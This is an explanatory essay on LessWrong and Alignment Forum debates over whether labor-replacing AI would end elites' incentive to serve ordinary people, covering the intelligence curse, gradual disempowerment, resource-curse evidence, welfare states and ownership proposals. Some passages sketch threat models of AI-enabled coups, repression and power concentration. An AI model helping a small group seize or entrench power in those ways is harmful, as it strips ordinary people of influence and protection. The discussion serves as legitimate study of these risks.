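# Critiques on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum of the claim that only labor keeps elites accountable

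## What is the claim that only labor keeps elites accountable?

The labor claim is that elites serve ordinary people only, or mainly, because elites need their work. "Elites" here means the people and organizations that control states, large companies and AI systems. In 2024 and 2025, several writers argued that labor-replacing AI would end this need, so ordinary people would lose both their wages and the main reason governments and companies treat them well. Labor-replacing AI means artificial intelligence, with robots where needed, that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people.

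Writers on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its sister site for AI safety research, the Alignment Forum, have argued over the claim since. By late 2026, AI agents had slowed hiring at the firms most exposed to them but had not replaced most work. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a US firm's exposure predicts 2.11 percent lower growth in its job postings over six months, with the decline concentrated among non-senior jobs.

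### From the butcher to the owners of capital

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an early version of the claim, was on LessWrong by April 2023. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post argues that industrial machines multiply what workers can make but make nothing without them, so the owners of machines have always needed workers. They have also needed those workers to be literate and paid enough to buy the goods. The post then considers a world in which some 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. These owners could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the strikers' labor, and revolts would be pointless too because robot soldiers would not change sides out of sympathy.

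In the comments on the post, someone argued that even the worst tyrant cannot get rid of most of the population, because the state would collapse. A commenter pointed out an exception, a tyranny funded by extracting and selling natural resources. Two years later, that exception had become the main example used to support the claim.

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) asked why states are ever nice to people. (L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He gave three reasons: the moral changes that followed the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and incentives. He expected AI to strengthen the second and affect the first in some complicated way, but focused on the third. He argued that since the industrial revolution a strong state has needed efficient markets,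 good schools and a prosperous middle class, so rivalry between states has pushed governments toward treating their people well. Before that, feudal lords did best by extracting wealth from an illiterate peasantry and spending it on war. After labor-replacing AI, he wrote, people would be "less a resource to be mined and more just irrelevant". They would also lose their leverage, because a strike or a threatened coup frightens a government only while it depends on the strikers or the soldiers.

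Laine was not mainly predicting poverty. He allowed that governments might pay a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. He also calculated how much richer the rich would have to become for charity to be enough. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, for the gift to equal $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months.

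He worried that whoever holds capital (data centers, factories, and the money to buy them) when talented AI arrives could keep their advantage permanently, with no upstarts to unseat them. Money today has trouble buying talent, because talent is rare and hard to judge, and talented people often won't sell it. But anyone with enough computing power can copy a talented AI. He called democracy the best thing people have going for them, but noted that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. People would come to depend on the benevolence of whoever holds power to be treated well, and he wanted them to lock in that benevolence while they still had something to bargain with.

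### The intelligence curse, step by step

In January 2025 Luke Drago made the argument's mechanism more precise and named it the intelligence curse, meaning the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI supplies the wealth. Drago and Laine then reworked their essays into a joint series, *The Intelligence Curse*, published in April 2025.

The mechanism starts with the return that elites get from people's work. A government that lives on taxes can raise its rates, but it can only tax what people produce, so it gains most in the long run by making them more productive. Companies likewise profit from what their employees make. Governments therefore have reason to spend on schools, roads, honest courts and safety nets that let people take risks, and companies have reason to spend on salaries and perks. Free laundry at a technology company may add little to revenue directly, but it may keep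 an engineer from leaving for a competitor. People with schooling and savings can then press for more, and they sometimes get it because they are worth keeping.

Then AI does the same work for less. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses to one that does not. Wages disappear, and income tax revenue with them, so the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. At that point, educating or housing an ordinary person no longer brings any return, while investing in better AI still does. Drago and Laine use teachers to answer the common reply that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody in power will have an incentive to fund the school. A UBI is not an easy solution either, because a state that taxes its AI companies to fund one risks falling behind states that let them reinvest.

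The evidence comes from countries that live off oil and minerals. They tend to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work, doesn't earn more from its oil by building better schools. Drago and Laine's leading example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

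The Congo is an awkward example because those minerals are untapped and bring in nothing yet. By the series' own figures, mining supplies about a third of Congolese state revenue, while oil supplies 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. The World Bank, in a passage the series quotes, blames the Congo's poverty on war and authoritarian rule. When Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, a commenter rejected the standard story of the resource curse for a similar reason, saying that the countries compared differ in too many other ways. One of the two replied with scholarship on how a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions, above all a 1997 book by the political scientist Terry Karl. That scholarship is better evidence than the Congo, but only of a tendency. Drago and Laine grant that rentier states vary, with Norway and Oman sharing their oil wealth widely and Equatorial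 Guinea hardly at all.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Rulers with oil money still need people to run the ministries and the army, but rulers with labor-replacing AI would not. Oil can also run out, or demand for it can fall, which gives rulers like Saudi Arabia's a reason to build an economy that employs their subjects. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when state budgets begin to look like those of resource exporters. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries.

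### Votes that rest on work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in the same month as Drago's essay. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without the need for an AI revolt. The researchers divide people's influence over large institutions into two kinds. Explicit influence is what people do on purpose to steer institutions, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for human labor and thought to run at all. They point out that implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

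The argument's key step is the claim that explicit influence weakens along with implicit influence. The economy is the clearest example. Shoppers' choices count only if they have money, and most people get their money from work. Labor has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that income. If labor's share falls toward zero and nobody redistributes the proceeds, most people's say in what gets made also falls toward zero.

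The state's dependence on labor is less obvious. Rulers need police and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup, so a government that abuses the population too badly puts itself at risk. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. AI could take over these jobs as well as supply the state's revenue. Elections might carry on as before, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, the security services could foresee protests and prevent them, and the state would lose less by rolling back civil liberties than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can make matters worse in one respect, because when a government hands out AI wealth to people who pay no taxes, it gains leverage over them and they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers.

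They leave open how bad the outcome would be. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to feed themselves while the economy booms.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In places, these writers say, or nearly say, that nothing but labor protects people. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors do not care about you "out of the goodness of their heart". Kulveit and colleagues write that societal systems have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". But participation is much broader than paid work and includes soldiering, staffing the courts and paying taxes without being forced to. Directly after the line about goodness of heart, Drago and Laine also give two reasons why the powerful do care: people offer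 a return, and people affect whether rulers keep power, through votes or credible threats. Only the first reason is about labor. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that losing the incentive does not guarantee that elites will stop caring.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that labor alone keeps elites accountable. A single lasting case of rulers who provide well for people whose work they do not need would refute it. The weak version is that the other checks depend on labor, so votes, courts and the threat of revolt would survive the end of work for a while and then fail. *The Intelligence Curse* mostly defends the weak version, and its best historical example fits that version. A later essay in the series recounts how bronze weapons, which were effective but scarce, put power in the hands of a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole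 armies, and once rulers needed massed infantry, power spread and inequality fell. The same essay calls the pull of incentives "not absolute" and acknowledges that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia.

The weak claim is more plausible than the strong one but much harder to test without a timescale, because if a welfare state outlives the need for workers, defenders of the claim can always say it hasn't decayed yet. In January 2025, Drago expected the outcome to lock in within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available. A commenter on the *Intelligence Curse* announcement doubted that economic pressure works nearly that quickly, and thought AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely dangers. One of the authors conceded that selection between competing states is often slow, but argued that it speeds up when technology does, that its effects tend to arrive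 all at once in a crisis such as a world war, and that rulers who can plan will act on an incentive before any rival forces them to. The author added that coups and lobbying also get easier once people have no economic role, which restates the weak claim. The commenter answered that all three factors would speed up coups and propaganda at least as much. That seems right, and it leaves open which danger would arrive first.

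### What the disagreement is about

A simple scheme, which none of these authors uses, helps to place the arguments. Elites provide for ordinary people when

R + D + S > C

where R is the return from people's work, D is the danger of ignoring them, S is sincere care for them, and C is the cost of providing. Labor-replacing AI takes R to zero.

Invented numbers show how the two claims differ. Let C be 10 and R be 12. On the strong claim, D and S are tiny, say 1 each, so losing R cuts the total from 14 to 2 and provision stops. On the weak claim, D may be large, say 11, because voters can throw a government out and soldiers can desert it. D and S then still add up to 12 without R, and the welfare state continues. But D depends partly on people's work. As machines replace the soldiers and officials, and citizens lose the money to organize, D falls to 8 and then to 5. The total is already below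 C when D reaches 8.

C also changes. The richer elites are, the smaller the share of their wealth it takes to give everyone a decent life, as L Rudolf L's calculation about the billionaires shows. Competition has the opposite effect, because a rival can spend on AI what a state spends on its people.

Critics can accept that R disappears. In 2023, one commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* agreed that labor would clearly have no real economic value in the long run, but disputed nearly everything the post inferred from that. The critics' case depends instead on whether elections keep D high for people who do not work, and whether S is enough once C is trivial to the very rich. Some critics would take the decision away from elites by building AI aligned with people in general, whereas Drago expects the powerful to build AI that obeys its owners.

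## Would democracy and the welfare state still protect people who do not work?

The critics' best evidence is that rich countries already support large numbers of people who do not work. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which researches the economics and progress of AI, discuss this in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). They point out that essentially all developed countries make large transfers to the destitute, to disabled people and especially to the elderly, although few people consider the recipients' labor very valuable. They accept that industry may have helped democracy by making it worthwhile to educate workers, who could then organize and strike. But they think it may be "too fatalistic" to expect democracy and welfare to disappear once workers are no longer needed.

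A commenter on Drago's January 2025 essay gave the pandemic as another example. The United States shut down much of its economy to protect people who were mostly old, even though letting Covid spread freely might have saved many taxpaying businesses and most taxpayers would have survived.

One answer is that today's non-workers live among voters who do work. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, someone asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. A commenter replied that workers care about their relatives, including those who cost more than they produce. Workers also have a self-interested reason, since a forty-year-old who votes for pensions probably has parents who receive them and expects to receive one later. After labor-replacing AI, a small group of owners would be paying for everyone else, most of them strangers. The commenter added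 that societies have often turned to genocide or eugenics against people they considered a burden, even when resources were not short.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the crudest form of the labor claim, that nobody gets back more than their own work is worth. But their case doesn't show what would happen if the workers who vote for pensions also lost their jobs. People without work would then be a much larger voting bloc than pensioners are now and could win any election fought over their incomes, though it is harder to say whether elections would still decide them.

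Trammell and Ho describe how transfers could last even if the recipients had no power. When one rich person cheats on his taxes today, the other rich people in effect organize against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that forces him to pay. They keep paying because the same system would force them to pay if they stopped. Nobody gains by cheating alone, so the system can last whether or not the rich need the poor as workers.

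The weakness is that the rich could change the system together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 owners pays 10 a year in tax, of which 1 funds courts and police and 9 supports everyone else. An owner who cheats alone saves 10 but pays a fine of 30. If all 100 agree to abolish the transfers and keep the courts, each saves 9 and nobody pays a fine. Trammell and Ho note that, by the same logic, the rich could support everyone through philanthropy alone, by making an annual gift a condition of cooperating with one another. They know of nobody who proposes relying on that, since some shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end it, so they look for stronger guarantees than a promise of payments.

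### A rich democracy that found oil

Drago conceded in the January essay that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the intelligence curse. A more pessimistic commenter replied that democracy itself depends on the masses' economic and military importance, and that another system would replace it once they lost that importance. In a separate thread, someone applied the same reasoning to a UBI, arguing that by the time people need one, nobody with the power to introduce it will want to.

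In reply, another commenter agreed that the need for workers and soldiers helps explain how democracies arose and why poor countries often lack them. But they doubted that this explanation applies to countries that are already rich and democratic, partly because people who have nearly everything they want gain less from a coup. They pointed to Norway, which did not become noticeably more authoritarian when the oil money arrived. Even if oil grew to 95 percent of its economy, the commenter expected Norway to stay democratic and to share enough that its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country does today.

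Another commenter objected that Congo and Nigeria are much more typical of resource-rich countries than Norway is. The first commenter replied that neither was a rich democracy beforehand, and joked that countries that were have a perfect record of one out of one. They admitted that a single case proves little, and that Norway gets far less than 95 percent of its income from oil. The objector then deleted the passage about Congo and Nigeria.

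Norway is also a limited example because most Norwegian adults still work, pay income tax and could serve in the army, so the state never stopped needing them. It is encouraging that Norway shows a democracy can handle a large income that its people did not earn, but the example cannot show what happens when people earn nothing. It also offers little comfort to the large majority of the world's population who do not live in a liberal democracy.

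Drago also had to defend the comparison with oil states against the commenter who rejected the standard story of the resource curse, and who complained that it never proves that good institutions alone saved Norway. In reply, Drago cited Terry Karl, who argues that states living off the same export come to resemble each other, and the historian Frederick Cooper, who wrote that oil needs few workers, many of them foreign, which leaves power with whoever controls the flow of oil. Drago also quoted the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who wrote that wars pushed European states into building tax systems only where rulers had no easier source of money. Centeno's Latin American examples included Peru, which abolished other taxes as though its guano, a valuable fertilizer, would last forever. In Chile, nitrate and iodine supplied half of state revenue by 1900, and the state grew without having to confront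 the country's inequality.

This serious body of work supports Drago on the general tendency, but the passage he quotes from Karl's book makes an exception for countries where "significant state building has occurred" before the resource arrives. Norway fits that exception, and the commenter who raised Norway was making a similar argument. In *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse* (2007), Karl also blames the political arrangements that develop around oil rather than the oil itself. On her account, a country with strong institutions when labor-replacing AI arrives would have a better chance than one without them.

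Some of the best evidence for Drago's side comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen and Hamang, 2022) found that, of 36 oil producers with at least ten years of falling output, 33 had become more democratic ten years after the peak. It also compared the countries with the general trend and with their own path before the peak, which makes it less likely that they were only following a worldwide move toward democracy. If losing oil income makes governments more democratic, then having it was probably holding democracy back. But the finding is about oil producers in general, many of them authoritarian, so it doesn't refute the Norwegian exception.

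### Why Oman built schools

Some rulers of authoritarian oil states are generous and others are not. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both had natural resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

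Drago quoted these figures correctly in his January essay, but the comparison is slightly inexact. Eibl and Hertog label the Omani figure child mortality and the Equatorial Guinean figure infant mortality, which normally covers only the first year of life. If the labels are right, the true gap is even wider, because child mortality includes infants. Equatorial Guinea's government also had much less time to spend its oil money well, since the country became a major producer only in the 1990s, while Oman had oil money from the late 1960s. But the shorter time cannot explain why most people in Equatorial Guinea were still living in abject poverty.

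Drago's essay also quotes Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil rulers, other things being equal, will enrich themselves and provide little welfare. The quotation stops just before they explain when rulers do provide it. They argue that rulers turn to welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government and the rulers think they can buy off its supporters. Oil makes this affordable, because a ruler can pay for both schools and soldiers without taxing the elite.

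The idea comes from Oman's history. Its old sultan, Said, refused to spend the new oil money on his people and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned openly Marxist and aimed to liberate the whole country, and a second movement soon began organizing in the cities. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Qaboos and the British believed that only development would prevent a revolution. Oman went from 750 pupils in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and from 3 schools in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Spending on the army grew too, and by 1976 the government had defeated the rebels.

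Eibl and Hertog tested the idea worldwide, since one country with a palace coup and powerful foreign advisers could easily be a special case. They compared each oil state that faced such a movement with a mix of countries that did not, weighted to match its earlier trends. Over the 15 years after the threat began, the threatened oil states provided health care and schooling more equally than the comparison mix, and their secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher. Separatist revolts had no consistent effect, and neither did threats to states without oil. The result held for leftist movements but not for religious or fascist ones, though there were few of those to study. It also didn't hold for income from minerals or foreign aid, where the sums were much smaller.

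Two of their other points should make Drago more cautious. They cannot tell from their method whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less welfare than rulers without oil. And most studies that find oil harms health and schooling compare oil states with other countries that have the same GDP per person. Since oil inflates GDP, these studies compare poor countries that have oil with countries that are rich for other reasons. The few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve human development.

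Oman nearly refutes the strong claim. Sultan Qaboos's money came from oil and he got little return from his subjects' work, yet he gave them schools and clinics. The refutation is incomplete because he still needed some of them as officials and soldiers. The case fits the weak claim much better, because Qaboos acted out of fear of revolt, and AI could remove that fear. Eibl and Hertog say that repression is risky partly because the security forces may defect. Said spent three-quarters of his budget on defense and still lost his throne. A ruler with machines that obey him could follow Said's policy at much less risk.

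Oman's later history supports the critics more. The leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the state has provided generous services ever since. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. Defenders of the weak claim can reply that this is still fear of the public, in a milder form. Even so, decades of welfare after the revolt ended fit badly with Drago's estimate that the outcome would lock in within one to five years.

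Welfare could also shrink without anyone abolishing it. A commenter in the Norway thread imagined a government that keeps paying a UBI that buys less each year, because owners divert resources to projects they consider worthier. People lose hope and have fewer children, and any violent protest gives the owners a reason to repress them. Each step would look legal and fairly small, so voters would have to notice the trend while their votes still counted.

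### Taxes, votes and the threat of revolt

Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Chris Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in the UK. He says a government funded by large technology companies could still be democratic, but would be more likely to listen to a narrow group of corporate interests.

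Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly everything in Kulveit and colleagues' paper but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, who complained about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes from their ability to strike, rebel, vote, or not be around to do the work when the system ignores them. He thinks the paper has too little about physical rebellion, and he expects people's ability to rebel to fade steadily.

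This amendment makes the argument harder to refute by pointing to pensioners, who pay little tax on work but vote in large numbers. It also creates a difficulty, because people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote. They would end up powerless only if votes also lost their force once strikes and rebellions had.

British history gives some reason to fear that democracy would not protect people who do not work. One commenter pointed out that taking power from kings was bloody. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing France execute Louis XVI. The same commenter thought that writers such as Voltaire had also persuaded some aristocrats, so force was not the only cause.

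Strikes still work in some places. Dorrell cites American dockworkers, who won protection against fully automated equipment in 2024, and Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. In both cases the employers still needed the strikers. But workers can be needed and still be ignored. Another commenter recalled the protests in Belarus after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election, which did not sway the government at all. The commenter attributed this to the protesters' lack of bargaining power, even though many of them had jobs.

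Drago gives an example of a democracy failing people who needed help. Commenters on his January essay were debating whether legislators are good enough to protect people who bring the state no revenue, and one remarked that legislators routinely pass harmful laws and sleep soundly. Drago agreed and cited the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit, which raised the benefit for American families with children. He wrote that it lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, a reduction of nearly 50 percent. That percentage overstates the credit's effect. Child poverty did fall by nearly half in 2021, but stimulus checks and other pandemic aid were reaching the same families. Drago also quoted an early study in which the first payments cut the share of low-income families without enough food by 7.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Congress let the expansion expire, and child poverty jumped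 the next year.

The example is evidence against the view that elections automatically protect the poor, but it gives little support to the labor claim. Many of the parents who lost the money had jobs, and nearly all the children would grow up to be workers, so a state that supported people for their future work had good reason to keep paying.

### Ownership as a safeguard

If a UBI depends on votes and votes may lose their power, people might be safer owning some of the machines. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital.

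| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash from the state | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder, and collects dividends even if the company moves abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect the dividends directly |
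| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Valuable equipment of their own | They can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it |

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Owners with a switch could stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that destruction devices on critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous, but they include it to show how far control could go.

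Trammell and Ho also ask why the state shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares or a family farm if they want security. One reason not to is that people who are used to earning wages might save too little. Another is that widespread ownership also protects people who aren't owners. The American Founders made this argument about guns, and Trammell and Ho think it could apply to capital in a world where the richest could mobilize self-replicating drones. The state might also be able to manage the investments more cheaply than millions of small owners could.

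In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup, suggested that the state could tax AI and give everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it in the market and spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that did not depend on the government choosing to redistribute again each year. The idea comes from rough notes, not a finished plan. Davidson agrees that states may lose interest in citizens whose labor has no value, which he sees as a route to power concentration, where a few people gain control over nearly everything. But he doubts that people who own capital would lose their economic power, especially if AI invested it for them.

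One of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers replied that property rights feel secure in countries like the US and the UK only because the state enforces them, and that people would depend on the state even more if everyone lived off investments. The researcher added that an income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of the king, who once had a real say in how to spend it and now has almost none.

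Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on it completely. Someone standing in for the researcher answered that wages limit the damage from a theft. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, and if AI replaced human labor, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The stand-in also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so ordinary investors could miss the biggest gains even if nobody stole anything.

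Davidson's proposed law would stop people from spending their capital, but it would not stop a government from seizing that capital or repealing the law. A kill switch on the machines people own would let them retaliate without going to court, but it would deter only a government that needed those particular machines and could not disable the switches first.

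## Would elites share out of goodwill once there is plenty?

Votes, strikes and kill switches protect people by giving elites something to lose if they ignore the public. Some critics think such pressure would hardly be necessary, because labor-replacing AI could make the world so rich that looking after everyone would cost almost nothing. They argue that even a little sincere care from elites would then be enough to make them share.

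### Plenty, on two conditions

A commenter on Laine's essay objected that it underplayed the point its opponents cared about most. People who say money won't matter after labor-replacing AI usually mean that nobody will need much savings to live comfortably. The commenter wrote that extreme abundance will meet everyone's material needs if humans keep control of AI.

The idea is appealing because sharing would take only a small fraction of a much larger economy's output. For example, if the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, which takes about ten doublings, 0.1 percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. A tax at that rate, or a few large donations, could give everyone today's average income, provided the population hadn't grown. This estimate is slightly optimistic, since an economy can make 1,000 times as many computer chips without making any more land.

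Laine agreed about material comfort, as his essay already had, but added a second condition, that some combination of culture, politics and incentives must keep holding back despotism. The commenter also expected existing governments to keep most resources at first. Laine likewise expected states to remain the most powerful institutions, but he thought his argument didn't depend on whether states or companies owned the data centers.

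He guessed that the real disagreement was over how much the powerful try to get away with. On his reading of history, ordinary people do well only when their welfare also serves the powerful, although material wealth always helps. He was therefore very skeptical that a good world would stay good once incentives stopped favoring it. If several rival powers all ran on AI, he wrote, in equilibrium each would put all its resources into AI competition and none into human welfare.

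Laine then made large concessions. He thought it far from certain that the world would reach that equilibrium. He noted that rivals can sometimes keep cooperating, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom found among communities that share pastures and fisheries. People might need only a "fairly trivial fraction" of the new economy to prosper. Or one power might win outright and end the competition, which would worry him for other reasons. Another commenter answered that Ostrom's kind of cooperation lasts because the parties have to keep dealing with each other, and AI weakens that need. This seems truer of ordinary people, whom elites could stop dealing with, than of rival elites, who would still be neighbors.

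The concession about a trivial fraction weakens the argument from competition more than Laine acknowledged. Two rival states might each reinvest whatever they don't spend on people, and grow in proportion to what they reinvest. If one spends nothing on people and the other spends 0.1 percent of its output, the second will be only 0.7 percent behind by the time the first has grown 1,000-fold. If it spent 10 percent instead, it would be half the size of its rival. Supporting people therefore barely slows growth once the economy is vast, because it takes so little of the output, but it slows growth much more before then. When output has only doubled, giving everyone today's average income still takes half of it. If competition stops states from spending on people, it will probably do so early, before there is plenty.

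### What a second galaxy is worth

The commenter who raised Norway's oil also expected wealth to make coups less attractive, because a general who already lives well has little to gain from seizing the state and much to lose.

Someone in the thread under Laine's essay worked through an example that points the other way. It assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, as economists often do:

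u = ln(w)

where w is dollars spent per day. Spending $1 a day gives a satisfaction of 0, and $1,000 a day gives about 7. The owner of a galaxy, who might spend $10^30 a day, gets about 69. Doubling w always adds ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the starting point. A second galaxy is therefore worth as much to its owner as a doubled income is to a moderately wealthy person today. The commenter expected the very rich to keep trying hard for more, just as people in developed countries now regard losing half their income as an extreme sacrifice.

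On this curve nobody gets close to having enough, which undercuts the argument about coups by an amount that depends on the gamble. Suppose a plotter lives on $1,000 a day, would fall to $1 a day if the coup failed, and would own a galaxy if it succeeded. The plotter risks 7 units on the curve to gain 62, so the coup is worth trying if its chance of success is slightly better than one in ten. Someone who already owns a galaxy and stakes everything on a second one risks 69 units to gain 0.69, and would need to be about 99 percent sure of winning. So the people with the most to gain from a gamble are those who are merely comfortable. Owners of galaxies would avoid gambles but would still want safe gains, such as lower taxes.

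Another commenter objected that many people think satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm implies, at least with today's technology. Most would say that going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 improves a life more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion, but the logarithm treats the two as equal. A curve with a ceiling reverses the result. If satisfaction is 1 − 1/w, then $1 a day gives 0, $1,000 gives 0.999 and a galaxy gives almost 1. The same plotter could gain no more than 0.001 and would need to be 99.9 percent sure of success. Nobody has measured which curve is right at such incomes.

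New technology could also give the rich more to want. One commenter pointed out that no amount of money could buy an iPhone in 1990. Another expected that money would buy greater intelligence, health and energy, which people today would pay almost anything for. When someone asked what a person could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one, the reply was that they could live twice as long if the planet's resources kept them alive.

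People also want things besides comfort. The first commenter on Laine's essay had set aside "scope-sensitive" preferences, which grow with the resources available, such as the wish to fill more of the universe with what one values. Laine added the wish to rank above other people, which no amount of wealth can satisfy for everyone.

Fear is a more serious problem for the argument, because it doesn't depend on how much elites value extra wealth, and plenty would give them even more to protect. In the Norway thread, a commenter predicted that factions would seize power because they believed a rival would otherwise destroy them. AI would make rivals easier to eliminate, and the threat of popular revolt would no longer restrain anyone.

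### A millionth of a fortune

The argument from altruism needs the least from human nature. A commenter in the same thread, unsure how convincing it was, set it out in four steps:

1. AI will bring unimaginable wealth.
2. Some people are at least slightly altruistic.
3. Some of those people will probably end up with a considerable part of the wealth and power.
4. They would rather give up a sliver of it, perhaps a millionth, than let the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history happen through their own inaction.

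Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has made similar arguments. His reply to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, allowed that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let even the poor "live like kings". It also suggested that voters who oppose wealth taxes while capitalism drives growth might feel differently about taxing immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A year later, his *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* joked that if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst that can happen to you is owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate.

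Present-day giving supports the fourth step more than skeptics acknowledge. A LessWrong commenter argued that billionaires are mostly selfish, citing a Forbes count showing that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given more than $250 billion to charity, less than 6 percent of their combined net worth. But 6 percent is 60,000 times a millionth. At that rate, Laine's calculation about American billionaires requires about 12,000-fold growth instead of 70,000-fold.

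A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had spent most of a career working with charities doubted that this money would reach most people. Wealthy donors were usually sincere, they wrote, but none gave enough, with few enough conditions, to change the lives of most of the people a charity meant to help. Larger fortunes would make the gifts big enough but would not remove the conditions. Others asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge, or if someone who had never made one captured all the wealth. Defenders replied that one donor would be enough, and that even a vain billionaire might enjoy being known for giving everyone a moon.

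The more winners there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be generous enough. For illustration, if each winner has an independent 20 percent chance of being generous enough, the chance that none of them is would be about 1 percent with 20 winners and 80 percent with only one. The altruism argument is therefore weakest when power is extremely concentrated, which is also when people would depend most on elites' goodwill.

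### What the generous would be up against

A donor also has to be able to protect the people they support. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared the poor to a white rhino that one billionaire wants to protect and another wants to kill for its horn. The commenter expected the decent rich to lose such contests because of their scruples. On LessWrong, another commenter suspected that the struggle for power would screen out many altruists, especially those unwilling to copy their rivals' methods. A third commenter thought altruists could win only by taking drastic action early, in effect using AI to overthrow the government, and that they weren't prepared to think about what that would mean.

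The person who set out the four steps asked what selfish elites would gain by raiding a sanctuary that someone else was paying for. Nobody gave a good economic answer. Poachers kill rhinos for their horns, but people whose work is worthless may have little that a galaxy's owner wants. People who replied mentioned sadism and the general danger of large differences in power, and asked why all the poor would end up in the sanctuary rather than under someone crueler.

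Another objection is that elites may stop being altruistic once altruism is inconvenient. One commenter argued that people adjust their beliefs to suit their interests, citing colonial slavery. European Christians had been relatively opposed to slavery, at least of other Christians, and had taken little interest in Africa. When New World farming needed cheap labor, they came to believe they had a religious duty to enslave Africans and convert them. Likewise, Europeans began wanting to "civilize" distant peoples once they had the ships and soldiers to make colonies profitable. The commenter thought an ideology could resist material incentives for some years or decades, but that elites would eventually ask why they were supporting people they didn't need.

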